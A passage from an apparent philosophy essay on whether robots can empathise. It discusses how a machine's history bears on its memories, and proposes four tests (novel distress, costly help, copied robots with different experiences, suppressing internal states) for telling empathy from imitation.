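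B does differ from A in other ways. If it tells Sam "I was there when you fell", it is wrong, though it can't tell this from its memory. It has never given up any charge for him, so it hasn't sent Perry's costly signal. If Sam is grateful for that afternoon, he should be grateful to A. A machine's history affects whether what it says about its past is true and what people owe it, but both are separate from whether it can empathise.

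An engineer could also build a robot C by inventing a whole year of playground memories and setting its connections to match. Everything C remembered would be false, yet it would respond to Sam as A and B do. Turkle's "Harriet" had something like false memories too, since it could recall summers at the beach that it had only received as text. But it had no states of its own for the memoir to connect with, so it resembles the phone more than it resembles C.

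People also inherit things they never learned, which weakens the objection a defender of origins could make that B and C got their empathy too easily. If the perception-action model is right, Mia was born with a tendency to match others' distress because it had helped her ancestors, and nobody would call her empathy fake for that reason. On Heyes's account, she had to learn the matching but still inherited the capacity for distress.

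How a machine was trained is still useful evidence for an observer who can't look inside it. If a chatbot learned to console people because raters preferred consoling replies, the ratings are enough to explain its words. If A learned to help through its own breakdowns, its help is more likely to involve states like the ones it had then.

### Telling empathy from its imitation

Four kinds of test could distinguish empathy from at least some imitations of it, so observers who can run them don't have to rely on a machine's history.

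A machine that has memorised suitable responses should fail when it meets distress unlike any in its training. Such distress is hard to find for a language model, which has processed accounts of almost every misfortune. Researchers could invent an animal that turns blue and stops moving when it overheats, explain how its body works without mentioning distress, and test whether the machine infers that a blue animal needs help. Success would be evidence of cognitive empathy beyond stock responses, but not of concern for the animal, since a clever con artist could also pass. Failure would be weaker evidence, because young children also misread unfamiliar needs.

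**Help that requires sacrifice.** A machine makes a sacrifice only if what it loses is bad for it. A bomb-disposal robot may lose an arm saving lives, but it has sacrificed nothing if nothing in it registers the loss as bad. Suppose instead a robot has the squared drive described earlier and gives Sam's drive half the weight of its own. Comforting him uses 15 units of charge and lowers his estimated drive by 2,000, which the robot counts as 1,000.

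| Robot's charge before helping | Rise in its own drive | Value of Sam's relief to it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 225 | 1,000 | comforts him |
| 40 | 2,025 | 1,000 | leaves him |

A robot with a fixed rule to comfort crying children would do it both times, so the refusal shows the robot weighing Sam's state against its own. People do this too, and Perry says they are less empathic when very tired. Passing the test would show that another's welfare counts in the robot's decisions, but not why, since a robot might help to gain approval or to stop an unpleasant noise. Researchers could check for these motives by running the test with nobody watching and letting the robot switch off its microphone.

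One test is whether a new shared experience changes how a robot responds to others. This is easier to test in robots than in people because robots can be copied. Researchers could leave one of two identical robots outside with Sam in a hailstorm that dents its casing, while the other receives the same video and sound indoors. Later, both would meet a stranger who is out in the hail. If the dented robot responds differently, its own damage must have contributed. The researchers would also have to check that it hadn't just become more sensitive to everything, as with the rats that had felt shocks.

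The change may not be an improvement, because people who have come through a hardship sometimes judge others facing it more harshly. A positive result would show that the robot's responses depend partly on what it has been through with others. It wouldn't show that a machine must have its own experiences to empathise, since an engineer could copy the dented robot's learning into the other one.

**Internal states that cause the behaviour.** This is the most direct test of empathy in the functional sense, and it has three stages:

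1. Researchers record the robot's internal activity when it is damaged or short of charge, and look for a pattern that these troubles have in common.
2. They check whether the pattern appears when Sam is hurt, and whether the robot still registers that he is the one in trouble.
3. They suppress the pattern while he is crying. If the robot can still say that he is hurt but does less to help, the pattern was one of the causes of its help.

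A machine that only produces the right words would fail at the first or second stage. A machine that passed all three would have a state that matches Sam's, was caused by his distress, and affects what the machine does. A functionalist would consider this affective empathy, at least in a simple form.

None of the tests can settle whether the robot feels anything. Mia could treat her colleague's staying late as evidence that he cared, because he was more likely to stay if he did. But if robots with and without feelings would pass a test equally often, passing doesn't make it more likely that the robot has feelings. The third stage of the last test comes closest to the source of the behaviour, but even in people, brain activity that usually accompanies pain can occur without pain.

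To judge from the results whether the robot feels, researchers would need a theory of which physical systems feel, and the available theories disagree. A functionalist would take success on all four tests as strong evidence of feeling, while someone who thinks that only living things are conscious would hardly change their mind. Mia can't observe Sam's feelings either, but their similar bodies and common ancestry give her good reason to think he feels pain as she does. Asking the robot wouldn't help much, because if it learned to talk from human writing, it could describe sadness fluently whether or not it had ever been sad.

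The tests can still expose some false claims. If a machine says "I feel sad with you" but its internal state is nothing like the one it enters when things go badly for it, a functionalist would agree with Turkle that the statement is untrue.
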